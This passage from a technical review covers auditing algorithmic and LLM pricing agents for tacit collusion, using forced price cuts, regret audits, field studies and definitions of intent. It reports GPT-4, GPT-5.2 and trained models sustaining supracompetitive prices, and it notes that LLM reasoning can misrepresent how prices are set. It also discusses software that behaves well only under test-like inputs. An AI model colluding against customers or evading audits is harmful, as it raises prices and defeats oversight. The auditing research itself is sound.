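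A coarse grid may explain both results. The 15 markups run from −50 to 200 percent, so the options nearest to the standard Nash markup of 47 percent are 39 and 57 percent. Most of the time, both firms chose a markup of about 60 percent, presumably the 57 percent option. In the standard model, a firm whose rival chooses 57 percent earns 0.262 by doing the same, 0.249 at the next lower markup and 0.220 at the next higher one. Two firms that both choose 57 percent are therefore competing normally, and their profit gain is 0.34, close to what the researchers found. If the rival is forced down to the Nash price, the other firm has little reason to respond, because switching to the lower markup would raise its profit by only about 1 percent. (Tinoco and colleagues list a product quality of 1 instead of the standard 2, but at that quality a 57 percent markup would earn less than the Nash profit,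 which contradicts their results.) The 4 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about whether deep Q-networks can learn to punish.

### Language models as pricing agents

A large language model is a network trained to continue text and then to follow instructions. It can set prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), each firm's model received a new prompt in every period. The prompt contained the firm's cost, up to 100 periods of market history, the notes the model had written to itself in the previous period, and the goal of maximising long-run profit. The model then wrote its reasoning, new notes and a price.

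When a language model sets prices, the state of its policy is the whole prompt. The prompt differs in every period, so attractors and basins no longer have an exact meaning, and an auditor can't test every possible input. Freezing the policy also does less than it did for a Q-table, because the model's weights don't change during the experiment anyway, and its behaviour can still change as the history and notes in the prompt change.

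Fish and colleagues placed two copies of GPT-4 in the standard model for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. One (the "profit prompt") repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other (the "undercutting prompt") pointed out that a price below the competitor's typically sells more. Both led to prices above the Nash price, but the profit prompt led to higher prices and nearly monopoly profits.

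To look for reward and punishment, Fish and colleagues did not force a price cut. They fitted a regression to the prices that the models had charged:

next price = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price

A positive b means that a firm tends to charge less after its rival charges less, and a positive a means that the change lasts. The last column of the table gives b/(1 − a), the eventual response to a lasting change of 1 in the rival's price. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model.

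| Model and prompt | a | b | Eventual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | 0.919 | 0.077 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting prompt | 0.829 | 0.165 | 0.96 |

Fish and colleagues consider the GPT-4 results consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that is steeper under the prompt that led to higher prices. But ordinary competition also makes b positive. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that between the Nash and monopoly prices, a firm's best one-period price changes by 0.36 to 0.44 for each unit change in its rival's price. The GPT-4 agents responded less than that. Tran and Yu also ran the regression on a language model that had no reason to punish, because it was told that only the current period's profit counts, and b was still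 0.21.

DeepSeek's eventual responses are well above the competitive range, but the estimates are very imprecise because a is close to 1. Two models' prices may also move together because both models are learning about the same market at the same time, even if neither reacts to the other. DeepSeek's b is larger under the undercutting prompt, where prices were lower.

Garra's main experiment provides more evidence against reading b as punishment. It tested three ways of lowering prices, with seven runs for each prompt and treatment. Under the profit prompt, the price index was 0.57 without intervention. It fell to 0.24 when the prompt warned of an antitrust regulator, to 0.08 when the researcher deducted expected damages for overcharging from profits, and to −0.37 when a third seller joined and priced at random near the Nash price. Prices were almost competitive under the damages treatment,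 but b rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Garra therefore warns against treating a positive b in that treatment as collusive punishment, since it may reflect both firms adjusting around a lower price.

### Cloning a running market

Tran and Yu applied forced price cuts to language models. They copy the market partway through a run, including each model's history and notes, and lower one firm's price by 10 percent for one period in the copy. They then continue both versions with the same random numbers, so that any differences come from the cut. They measure how far the rival's price falls in the next period for each unit of the cut. If both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1.

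Copies are not always identical. When Tran and Yu made copies without a price cut, answers from models run on their own computers agreed in 94 to 98 percent of calls, compared with 23 to 45 percent for models they could reach only through OpenAI's interface. The mismatch adds noise, so tests of such models need more repetitions.

As a check, the researchers told one model to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut by charging the Nash price for one period. The test measured a response of 1.72, about what this rule implies. For Q-learning agents, the response was 1.30. They also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had found.

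Tran and Yu count a response to a price cut as punishment if it is larger than that of a competitor who always charges the most profitable one-period price, and if the cut is unprofitable. This comparison is weak when prices start high. A firm that charges 1.78 but returns to ordinary competition after a rival cuts to 1.61 would lower its price to about 1.53, a drop nearly 1.5 times the size of the rival's cut. The measure therefore counts responses that deter price cuts, whether or not the firm gives up any profit to punish. Tran and Yu accept this and use "enforcement" for any rule that deters cuts.

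Among the untrained models Tran and Yu tested as pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary competitor. It did not do this when told to consider only current profit, which suggests that the response depends on concern for later profit. Even so, only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. Fish and colleagues report high prices with GPT-5.2 in their own setting. Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter, and in two of them prices were still falling at the end.

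### Deterred or deterring

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models against different opponents, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run for each opponent. The last column is in units of one period's Nash profit.

| Trained against | Price index with its copy | Response to a 10% cut | Deviator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
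| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | not significant |
| A rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A rival that often undercuts | 1.16 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Models trained against a rival that copied their prices learned that cutting prices is unprofitable, so they kept their prices high. But that rival never cut first, so they never learned to respond to a cut. Two of these models together charge twice their cost, and either could undercut the other without retaliation. Models trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its cuts. Two of these models charge the same price as the first pair and earn nearly the same profit, but a 10 percent cut loses money because the other firm copies it. Because prices are nearly constant, a regression like that of Fish and colleagues has no variation to fit, and only the forced cut reveals the difference between the pairs.

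The enforcement was fragile, appearing in four of nine training runs, and even in those runs price cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable. These models also copied price rises, whereas Q-learning agents respond to a rise with a price war. A rule of copying the rival's last price explains these models' responses to both cuts and rises, and it deters large cuts as a side effect.

Copying prices from the prompt complicates every test of this kind, because a forced cut puts a new number into the rival's prompt. When Tran and Yu added a line with a low "reference price" to the prompt, most of their trained models opened at that price, and 12 of 19 then kept it instead of the price they had learned. An auditor should therefore also run a version where the prompt includes the low number as something other than the rival's price.

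None of the trained language models learned on its own to respond to a price cut with a costly price war, although this would have stopped the rival's undercutting and earned the models more. They tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, with thirty times as much experience. When the researchers inserted price wars into the training, the language models learned to use them, but most did so only in situations like the inserted ones. A test at one price level may therefore miss a punishment that a network carries out at another.

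### Is written reasoning evidence?

Unlike a Q-table, a language model produces written reasons for its prices. Fish and colleagues split GPT-4's plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mention a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 percent of those 221 came from the profit prompt.

The researchers tested whether such sentences affect prices using a procedure they call implantation. They reset a run to an early period, replaced one model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted the rest of its notes and let it set a price. Across 3,024 trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. In 4,032 trials from the same points, prices were on average 0.038 lower when the sentence was about undercutting. The researchers deleted the other notes in both cases, so the deletion cannot explain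 the difference of 0.077.

The experiment shows that the notes influence prices, as expected since they are part of the next prompt, but it is weaker evidence that fear of retaliation keeps prices high. One implanted sentence contains the advice to "avoid drastic drops in our price" to prevent a price war. That advice could raise the price regardless of the reason given. A better control would give the same advice for another reason, such as that customers dislike unstable prices. If prices rose just as much, the mention of a price war would not matter. Editing the general instructions has a similar limitation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports lower prices when the prompt told models to avoid tacit collusion, but this does not show why they priced high without that instruction.

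Garra also counted sentences about price wars but did not edit them. There were 1,610 without intervention, 503 with the warning, 670 with the damages and 160 with the third seller. Garra concludes that all three interventions reduced such language. However, the first count appears to cover 42 runs and the others 14 each. The averages per run are about 38, 36, 48 and 11, so only the third seller clearly reduced it. With the damages, the models mentioned price wars more often, even though they priced almost competitively.

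In the forced price cuts, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, mentioned them in up to 16 percent of responses but never retaliated. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine language models and found that the most collusive one accurately stated its intent to cooperate, but its reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning was most faithful in this sense still priced above the Nash level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning cannot be a safeguard on its own.

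Written reasoning is therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. If a model writes in its notes that it will match any price cut, the auditor can test this by forcing a cut. An auditor can learn more by editing the price history and the notes separately. Tran and Yu's forced cuts change the history that the rival sees without changing its earlier notes, while implantation changes only the notes. An auditor could combine them by forcing a cut and then letting the rival respond in two copies of the market, with its notes about price wars removed from one. If the rival matches the cut in both, those notes do not cause the response.

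### Looking inside the network

All of this evidence comes from prices and written text. The numbers a network computes between its input and output, called activations, might also show what a response depends on. Fish and colleagues describe interpreting language models as a central challenge in computer science and study behaviour instead. For networks as small as Frick's, activations would add little, since a sweep over the two input prices already shows what the policy does at every pair of prices.

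For a language model, an auditor could record the activations after a forced price cut and after a forced price rise, and look for a pattern that distinguishes the two. A model may encode a price cut without using that information to set its price, so the auditor would also have to alter the pattern and check whether the price changes. This is possible with open-weight models such as those Tran and Yu trained, but not with GPT-5.2, which they could access only through OpenAI's interface. None of the network and language-model studies described above reports such an experiment.

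## From simulation to a pricing system in use

Tran and Yu tested GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's interface, but they wrote the demand formula, ran both firms and knew every input. An auditor of a real firm starts without this control or knowledge. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, an authority would need to obtain a fixed snapshot of the policy in use, the variables it responds to, the prices it can choose, the length of its memory, and the rule that determines how one state leads to the next. To find out whether a price cut is profitable, the auditor also needs a model of costs and demand, and something to stand in for the rival.

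No published audit appears to have forced a price cut on a policy that a firm uses. The published tests all seem to involve policies that researchers themselves trained or prompted. In August 2026, Eschenbaum and Meylahn still listed validation on deployed systems as future work.

### The version in use

A firm may have retrained its policy since it set the suspicious prices, or it may give the tester a harmless policy instead. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) recalls the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which car software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Pricing software could likewise behave well only on inputs that look like a test.

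An auditor can feed the policy that a firm hands over the inputs recorded in the market and compare its prices with those the firm charged. This catches a crude substitution, but it tests the policy only in states that occurred in the market. In the two-price game, a firm that uses grim trigger could hand over "always high", and the two policies would set the same prices as long as nobody had cut. A forced cut would then look profitable, and the auditor would clear a firm that punishes. Requiring firms to archive every version when it goes live would be safer.

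### Inputs and memory

Suppose a policy uses prices from the last two periods and lowers its own price only if the rival priced low in both. An auditor who assumes the policy uses only one period, and so forces only one-period cuts, will see no response and conclude that nothing deters undercutting. Omitting an input can have the same effect. If a policy follows a rival's cut only when the firm has plenty of stock, a test that leaves the stock level at zero will not trigger the response.

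Longer memory also makes the policy much harder to read in full. If each of n firms chooses from m prices and the policy uses the last l periods, there are m^(nl) possible states. Here is the calculation for three petrol stations with 20 possible prices each:

| Periods remembered | States | Time to query them all at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20³ = 8,000 | 8 seconds |
| 2 | 20⁶ = 64 million | 18 hours |
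| 3 | 20⁹ = 512 billion | 16 years |

A fourth station would raise the two-period figure to 25.6 billion states, which would take about ten months to query. Any further input, such as stock or the time of day, would multiply the total again.

A forced cut needs only a tiny fraction of these queries. The auditor starts from the current state, tries the other 19 prices and follows each path for a few dozen periods. The growth in states mainly affects the graph measures and the calculation of the best plan, which need the policy's price in far more states. Eschenbaum and Meylahn warn that sampling the states could miss the off-path responses that matter. They also point out that a learning algorithm faces the same growth in states, so commercial policies probably work with a summary of past prices. A policy that uses only its own last price and the lowest rival price has 400 states in this example,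 but the auditor has to know that the policy uses this summary.

### Costs and demand

The same response can deter price cuts in one market and fail to deter them in another. In the earlier example of a cut from 1.78 to 1.61, the firm gained 0.032 and then lost 0.073. If customers switch more readily, with μ = 0.10 instead of 0.25, the same prices give a gain of 0.138 and then a loss of 0.131, so the cut is slightly profitable overall. An auditor who used 0.25 when the true value was 0.10 would wrongly report that the response deterred the cut. Price records may not be enough to determine the right value, because when prices hardly move, there is little evidence of how customers would react to a cut.

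A mistake about costs can make high prices look competitive. If the auditor believes the cost is 1.30 when it is actually 1, the Nash price appears to be about 1.74 instead of 1.47. A price cut from 1.78 to 1.61 then seems to lower the firm's profit from 0.199 to 0.181 even if the rival never reacts, so an unprofitable cut would no longer be evidence of punishment.

### The rival

Ideally, the auditor has both firms' policies. An authority might be able to demand them, but a firm that audits itself can't expect to get its competitor's. With only one firm's policy, an auditor who knows demand and the rival's costs can still calculate the rival's best plan against that policy, and so find out whether that policy deters the rival. Finding out whether the firm itself is deterred requires the rival's policy.

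The auditor needs a stand-in for the rival to do that, and a small error in the stand-in can reverse the result. Suppose the 15-price win-stay lose-shift policy described earlier, whose real rival charges 1.78, instead faces a stand-in that always charges 1.74, one grid step lower. The two firms' last prices are then never both 1.78 or both 1.47, so the policy charges 1.47 forever. The auditor would classify it as competitive, even though it sustains high prices with its real rival. Learned policies can be just as sensitive, judging by how far prices fell when researchers paired them with different rivals.

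A stand-in that copies the firm's last price can also create deterrence, because it makes a one-period cut from 1.78 to 1.61 unprofitable even though the real rival might have ignored the cut. Fitting the stand-in to the rival's price records helps only if the records contain some cuts. The auditor should at least check that the policy and the stand-in together reproduce the recorded prices, and then repeat the forced cut with several plausible stand-ins. The test is inconclusive if the result depends on which stand-in is used.

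### Policies that keep learning

Many commercial policies probably keep learning while they set prices, and a snapshot leaves that learning out. If the auditor can copy the whole system, they can separate the stored response from new learning by running it four times from the same saved state, with and without the price cut, each with learning on and off. If the rival's price falls after the cut even with learning off, the policy already contained the response. If it falls only with learning on, the updates caused it, as they would for the learners studied by Banchio and Mantegazza or by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues.

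Hartline and colleagues doubt that simulated tests can clear a pricing algorithm, partly because the inputs in a real market may differ from any the regulator simulated. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, are more optimistic. They suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulation before firms use them, and flag any that keep prices high by responding to rivals' cuts with a trigger strategy. The two views are compatible if authorities use the tests to find punishment and not to certify its absence.

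### German petrol stations

Studies of real markets avoid simulation errors because the customers and rivals are real, but researchers can't see the pricing policies. The best-known study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which used price data from every German petrol station for 2016 to 2018. Clark and Ershov summarise it in an article with the same title. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it. The researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 30 percent of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

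Stations with better managers might adopt software sooner and also earn more. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters' decisions don't depend on conditions at one station.

Stations without a competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in margins. In postcodes with two stations, margins rose by about 38 percent if both adopted, and did not change if only one did. Better demand forecasts should have helped the lone stations too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. In the published version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all of them adopted. The average effect across all adopters is less stable. It was 9 percent in 2021, while Clark and Ershov give a later figure of about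 15 percent, based on four measures and with only about 20 percent of stations classified as adopters.

According to the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. Over a similar period, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, while their response to price rises didn't change in the same way. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues take this as evidence that the algorithms had learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

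The delay is consistent with learning, but not with the learning speeds in the simulations. If prices change hourly, a year has only 8,760 periods, while Frick's networks needed 50,000 and Q-learning needs around a million. Commercial software may learn faster because, according to its developers' promotional material, it first trains on historical data. But the delay could also have occurred because managers changed the settings after seeing rivals match every price cut, or because the software was updated.

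The response to price cuts is closer to deterrence than that of Q-learning policies, which also start price wars after price rises. But an ordinary competitor selling almost identical fuel would also match a cut at once. Price data alone can't show whether a station gave up profit by responding. The researchers also don't know which software each station used, and they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software, because rivals that use the same program might be coordinating through it.

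### Online sellers

Automated pricing rules in online retail seem to be simpler. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2021) examined hourly prices at five large online retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, and the faster ones appeared to use automatic rules that depend on rivals' prices. In the published version, Brown and MacKay (2023) use a model to show that such rules can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

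The standard model can illustrate why. Suppose one firm's software instantly charges the most profitable one-period reply to its rival's price, and the slower rival knows this. The slower firm then does best by charging about 1.64, and the software replies with about 1.55. Both prices are above the Nash price of 1.47. The slower firm earns 0.237 and the faster one 0.295, both more than the Nash profit of 0.223. If an auditor forced the slower firm down to 1.47, the software would follow, and the slower firm's profit would fall to 0.223. The cut would be unprofitable even though the software never gives up any profit to punish it. The faster firm also charges less in this example, which fits the finding in Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* that retailers with faster pricing have lower prices.

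Musolff, in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that online sellers who started using repricing tools lowered their prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by about 10 percent. Vendors then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors followed, and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent.

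A reset resembles a forced price rise in a real market. Rivals respond by raising their own prices, whereas in the Q-learning experiments they started a price war. A rule that always slightly undercuts the cheapest rival would explain this response, because such a rule follows the rival's price up as well as down. The resulting prices rise and fall in cycles, though Musolff found that such cycles were still relatively rare.

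### Auditing regret instead

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that needs no forced deviation, copy of the policy, demand model or stand-in. It uses the seller's own records to check whether the seller could have earned more by pricing differently. The measure is calibrated regret, also called swap regret. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most in the same periods, with the rivals' prices left as they were. The missed profit from all these replacements, averaged over all T periods, is

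calibrated regret = the maximum over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the price charged in period t, uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that period, and σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each price.

Comparing the seller's earnings with those from the best single price would be too lenient. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, a seller who can recognise customers with low valuations charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned the seller more, but charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 would have. Calibrated regret detects this missed gain.

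Calibrated regret doesn't account for retaliation, because it is calculated with the rivals' past prices held fixed. Two firms in the standard model that always charge 1.78 each have a regret of about 0.032 per period, which is the gain from charging 1.61 instead. Their regret is the same whether they would punish a price cut or have failed to learn that a cut is profitable. The audit therefore tests whether a seller prices competitively, but doesn't identify the reason when it doesn't. Hartline and colleagues accept that some sellers who fail will not have colluded. They consider the standard fair because algorithms that meet it are readily available.

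The records contain only the sales at the price charged, so the auditor has to estimate what other prices would have sold. The seller's algorithm reports the probability of each price in each period, and the auditor weights each observation by the inverse of that probability, so a sale at a price chosen with 5 percent probability counts 20 times. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is no more than twice a target level.

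In the original version, the algorithm must charge each available price at least some of the time. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* removes this requirement. For a price the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the highest sales the records allow, usually the sales at the next lower price the seller did charge.

The audit can require an enormous amount of data. With ten possible prices, the highest being 1, a target regret of 0.01, at least a 1 percent chance of choosing each price, and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 170 billion periods. That many are guaranteed to be enough, and far fewer may do in practice, but the method clearly suits markets with very frequent sales.

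A more basic difficulty is that the auditor doesn't know the seller's cost, so it uses whichever cost in a plausible range makes the estimated regret smallest. In a simulation for the refined audit, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the auditor's plausible range included 0.30.

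### Coordination that leaves each record unchanged

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) shows that some harmful coordination can pass a regret audit even when the auditor doesn't have to guess at costs. The paper considers auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each submit bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. The higher bid averages 2/3 if the bids are independent but only 1/2 if they are always identical, so the seller earns less when the bidders coordinate. Because each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases, any test that compares one bidder's prices with a competitive benchmark flags coordinated bidders exactly as often as honest ones.

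The regret audit fails for a different reason. Coordinated bidders have some regret, because each could earn more by adjusting its bids to the shared pattern, but the noise in honest bids also causes regret. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the missed profit was 0.0193 without coordination and 0.0047 when the noise in the bids was almost perfectly coordinated, so a threshold lenient enough for honest bidders would also let the coordinated ones pass. This depends on noise reducing honest bidders' profit, and Xu and colleagues leave the general claim as a conjecture.

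Such coordination needs no agreement, since two firms might simply use the same language model. In tests with 20 models, the unexplained parts of two agents' bids had a correlation of 0.053 if the agents ran on the same model with different prompts, and almost exactly zero if they ran on different models. A correlation that weak would be hard to detect in practice. In 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, bids from ordinary pairs of bidders were already so similar that a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators instead count the independent decision-makers in a market.

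A forced deviation would not reveal this conduct either, because the bidders don't respond to each other's past bids. An auditor with access to both agents could give them the same auction data many times and check whether their bids move together.

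## What the probes can show about intent

A firm's pricing policy can punish price cuts even if no one at the firm wanted it to. An auditor therefore has to separate three questions: whether the policy punishes price cuts, whether prices are high because the punishment makes cuts unprofitable, and whether the firm or its staff intended this.

Suppose two managers agree to program their systems to charge 1.925 in every period. They intend prices to be high, but neither policy punishes price cuts. Suppose instead that two firms that have never been in contact each buy a learning algorithm, and both algorithms learn win-stay lose-shift. Both policies punish cuts, and the punishment keeps prices high, though nobody intended that. In the two-price pair that den Boer and colleagues constructed, only one firm responds to its rival's cuts. That firm faces no punishment itself, so punishment can't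 explain why it keeps its own price high.

### Intention without a mind

A Q-table has no beliefs or wishes in the ordinary sense, but some definitions of intention only require knowing what a choice depends on. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by the probabilities it gives to different ways the world might work and by how much it values each outcome. Roughly, the agent acts in order to bring about an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good had that outcome been guaranteed. Someone who takes an umbrella to stay dry would leave it at home if they were certain to stay dry anyway. The umbrella also makes their bag heavier, but they would still take it if the bag were going to be heavy anyway, so the weight is a side effect.

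*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) develops this idea for machine learning systems and uses it to infer the intentions of trained agents and language models from their behaviour. *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (Ashton, 2022) starts from criminal law instead. It defines both direct intent, where the outcome is the actor's aim, and oblique intent, where the actor does not want the outcome but foresees it as practically certain.

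The first definition is easy to adapt to prices. Let r(p) be the prices the rival will charge later if the firm charges p now, and let V(p, r) be the firm's estimate of its discounted profit from charging p when the rival's later prices are r. The firm charges p in order to keep its rival's later prices high if

V(p, r(p)) ≥ V(p′, r(p′)) for every other price p′, and

V(p′, r(p)) ≥ V(p, r(p)) for at least one other price p′.

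The price p is the best choice once the rival's reply is taken into account, but it would not be if the rival's later prices were fixed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require the outcome to be the best that the agent considers possible. The outcome here meets that condition because a firm always earns more when its rival charges more.

In this example, two firms use the 15-price version of win-stay lose-shift. They normally charge 1.78 and respond to a departure from that price by charging 1.47 for one period. The table shows one firm's discounted profit over two periods, calculated with the logit formula.

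| Rival's price in the second period | Firm keeps charging 1.78 | Firm cuts to 1.61, then follows its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the rival's policy | 0.630 | 0.564 |
| Fixed at 1.78 | 0.630 | 0.671 |

The price cut loses 0.066 if the rival replies and gains 0.041 if the rival can't. If the firm's estimates are accurate, it charges 1.78 to keep its rival's price high, which meets the definition.

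The low price does not meet the definition of intention. In the punishment period both firms charge 1.47, which earns more against a rival charging 1.47 than any other price on the grid. The firm would therefore have no reason to charge anything else if the rival's later prices were fixed. So a policy can punish without pricing low in order to punish, and an auditor who looks for intention only in the price war will miss it.

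An auditor can also run a practical test by guaranteeing that the rival's price will stay the same. The guarantee doesn't change the output of a frozen Q-table, which still charges 1.78 when both previous prices were 1.78, so the auditor has to let the algorithm learn again against a rival whose price never changes. With a language model, the auditor can state in the prompt that a contract fixes the rival's price at 1.78. If the model then undercuts, its earlier high price depended on the rival's expected reaction.

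### Four requirements

If punishment keeps prices high, and the policy punishes for that reason, an auditor should find four things:

1. The low price depends on the rival's departure from the settled price.
2. The low price costs the punishing firm something in the current period.
3. The policy's own estimates of what a cut would earn reflect the rival's reply.
4. The high price disappears when the punishment is removed.

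Forcing one seller to cut its price, with a forced price rise as a control, tests whether its rival's low price depends on the deviation. In the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited, rivals nearly always lowered their prices after a cut, but they did so almost as often after a rise. The low price therefore depends on the other seller having changed its price, and hardly at all on whether the change did any harm.

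To measure the cost of a reply, the auditor compares its profit with that of the most profitable one-period reply. In the 2020 experiment and the 2026 audit, the difference was close to zero on average. A costly reply would be strong evidence of a longer plan. The absence of a cost is weak evidence against one, because win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger both punish with the Nash price, which costs nothing when the rival charges it too.

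To check the policy's own estimates, the auditor needs three long-run values. In the example above, keeping the price at 1.78 is worth 6.46, while a cut is worth 6.39 if the rival replies and 6.67 if the rival stays at 1.78 for good. An entry near 6.39 for the cut in the firm's Q-table would show that the estimate accounts for the rival's reply. An entry of 5.50 would also keep the firm from cutting, but it would be wrong. The published audits report prices and profits after a cut, but not this comparison. It matters because the estimates in Courthoud's algorithms made a cut look unprofitable even though the rival could not react to one.

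Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer indirect evidence about the estimates. They argue that as exploration fades, training visits fewer and fewer states and leaves the other entries almost untrained. They therefore predicted that a finer price grid would weaken coordination. To test this, they retrained 1,024 pairs at each grid size for the same two million periods. The average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. With 100 or more prices, nearly every pair ended at the same level.

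Even on the finest grid, prices stayed above the competitive level, with an index of 0.23. That index corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which the logit formula gives as the most profitable price against a rival that prices at random. With 200 prices, each table has eight million entries, so two million periods of training leave at least three quarters of them unchanged. These policies have probably learned little beyond how to price against a random rival, and their estimates can hardly contain a threat of punishment.

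The hardest requirement to test is that the high price disappears without punishment. Profits fell close to the competitive level when Calvano and colleagues removed the algorithms' memory, but that also made the learning problem far smaller. In a cleaner test, the auditor would take a trained pair, edit one firm's table so that it charges 1.78 whatever happens, freeze it, and let the other firm explore and learn again. As a control, the auditor would repeat this with the table unedited. If the learner keeps its high price only when the rival's responses are intact, those responses were holding the price up. Courthoud has in effect run the control in a smaller market, and his retrained algorithms moved away from their old prices even though the rival could still respond.

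In the 2026 audit, an average firm could gain 17.5 percent from the best plan, which is evidence against full deterrence. It is less clear evidence against intention, because people also act on false beliefs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the trained pairs resemble a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each firm's beliefs are right about undisturbed play and never tested elsewhere. Such a policy might price high because every price cut has a lower value in its table. But if the table is wrong about what a rival would do, the policy's estimate of a punishment causes the high price, not the punishment itself.

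### Judging the strategy

Harrington's article on competition law proposes a rule that wouldn't require proof of intent. He argues that when programs choose their own pricing rules without human intervention, the resulting collusion doesn't violate the main US cartel law, because no people have agreed to anything. He would instead prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright, and a firm would be liable for using one whatever its managers intended.

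Harrington argues that competing firms harm customers when their strategies reward high prices and punish price cuts. A court can't see a strategy inside a manager's head, so it looks for messages between managers instead. When software sets the price, the court can examine the strategy itself and no longer needs the messages. To decide what to prohibit, Harrington proposes training algorithms in simulated markets and looking for properties that are present when prices end up high and absent when they end up competitive. Researchers would then test how prohibiting those properties affects prices.

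The proposal also answers an old objection about remedies. Hartline and colleagues quote Stephen Breyer, who wrote as an appeals judge in 1988 that courts tolerate interdependent pricing because they can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. A court can give such an order about a program by specifying the forbidden response, and an auditor can check whether that response is gone. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that the reasons for permitting tacit collusion between people don't apply to algorithms, so existing US law already covers tacit collusion by algorithms.

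The main weakness is that the property to prohibit is hard to identify. Learned responses to a price cut vary from run to run, and a ban on lowering prices after a rival does would prohibit ordinary competition. A workable rule would have to cover the whole combination in the table above, in which a high price is the firm's best choice only because of how the rival will respond. An authority could test for that, but it would need both firms' pricing policies and a good estimate of costs and demand.

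### Judging only whether the policy is optimal

Den Boer and colleagues object to the idea of a strategy. They write that an algorithm is, in general, a rule that turns all its data into a price, and that a "strategy" is a human interpretation of the resulting prices. This interpretation suits Q-learning with one period of memory, which is built to learn a price for each state, but not algorithms that don't store prices this way. Following them, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso write that algorithms are "neither tempted nor deterred". On this view, an auditor can ask whether a policy is a best response to its rival's policy, but asking whether it feels threatened adds nothing testable.

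This is a strong argument, because everything we can test about whether a policy is "deterred" seems to concern profits. If a policy is not a best response, calling it deterred hides that it is missing a better option. Den Boer and colleagues call the resulting high prices "collusion by mistake".

But one optimality test is not enough, because two firms are each at a best response both at the Nash price and at 1.78 if they punish each other's cuts. The auditor has to calculate the best response twice, once with the rival's replies and once with the rival's later prices fixed. The two calculations give the same answer at the Nash price but different answers at 1.78, and the definition of intention identifies this difference. The definition doesn't refer to threats, so someone who accepts only claims about optimality can still use it.

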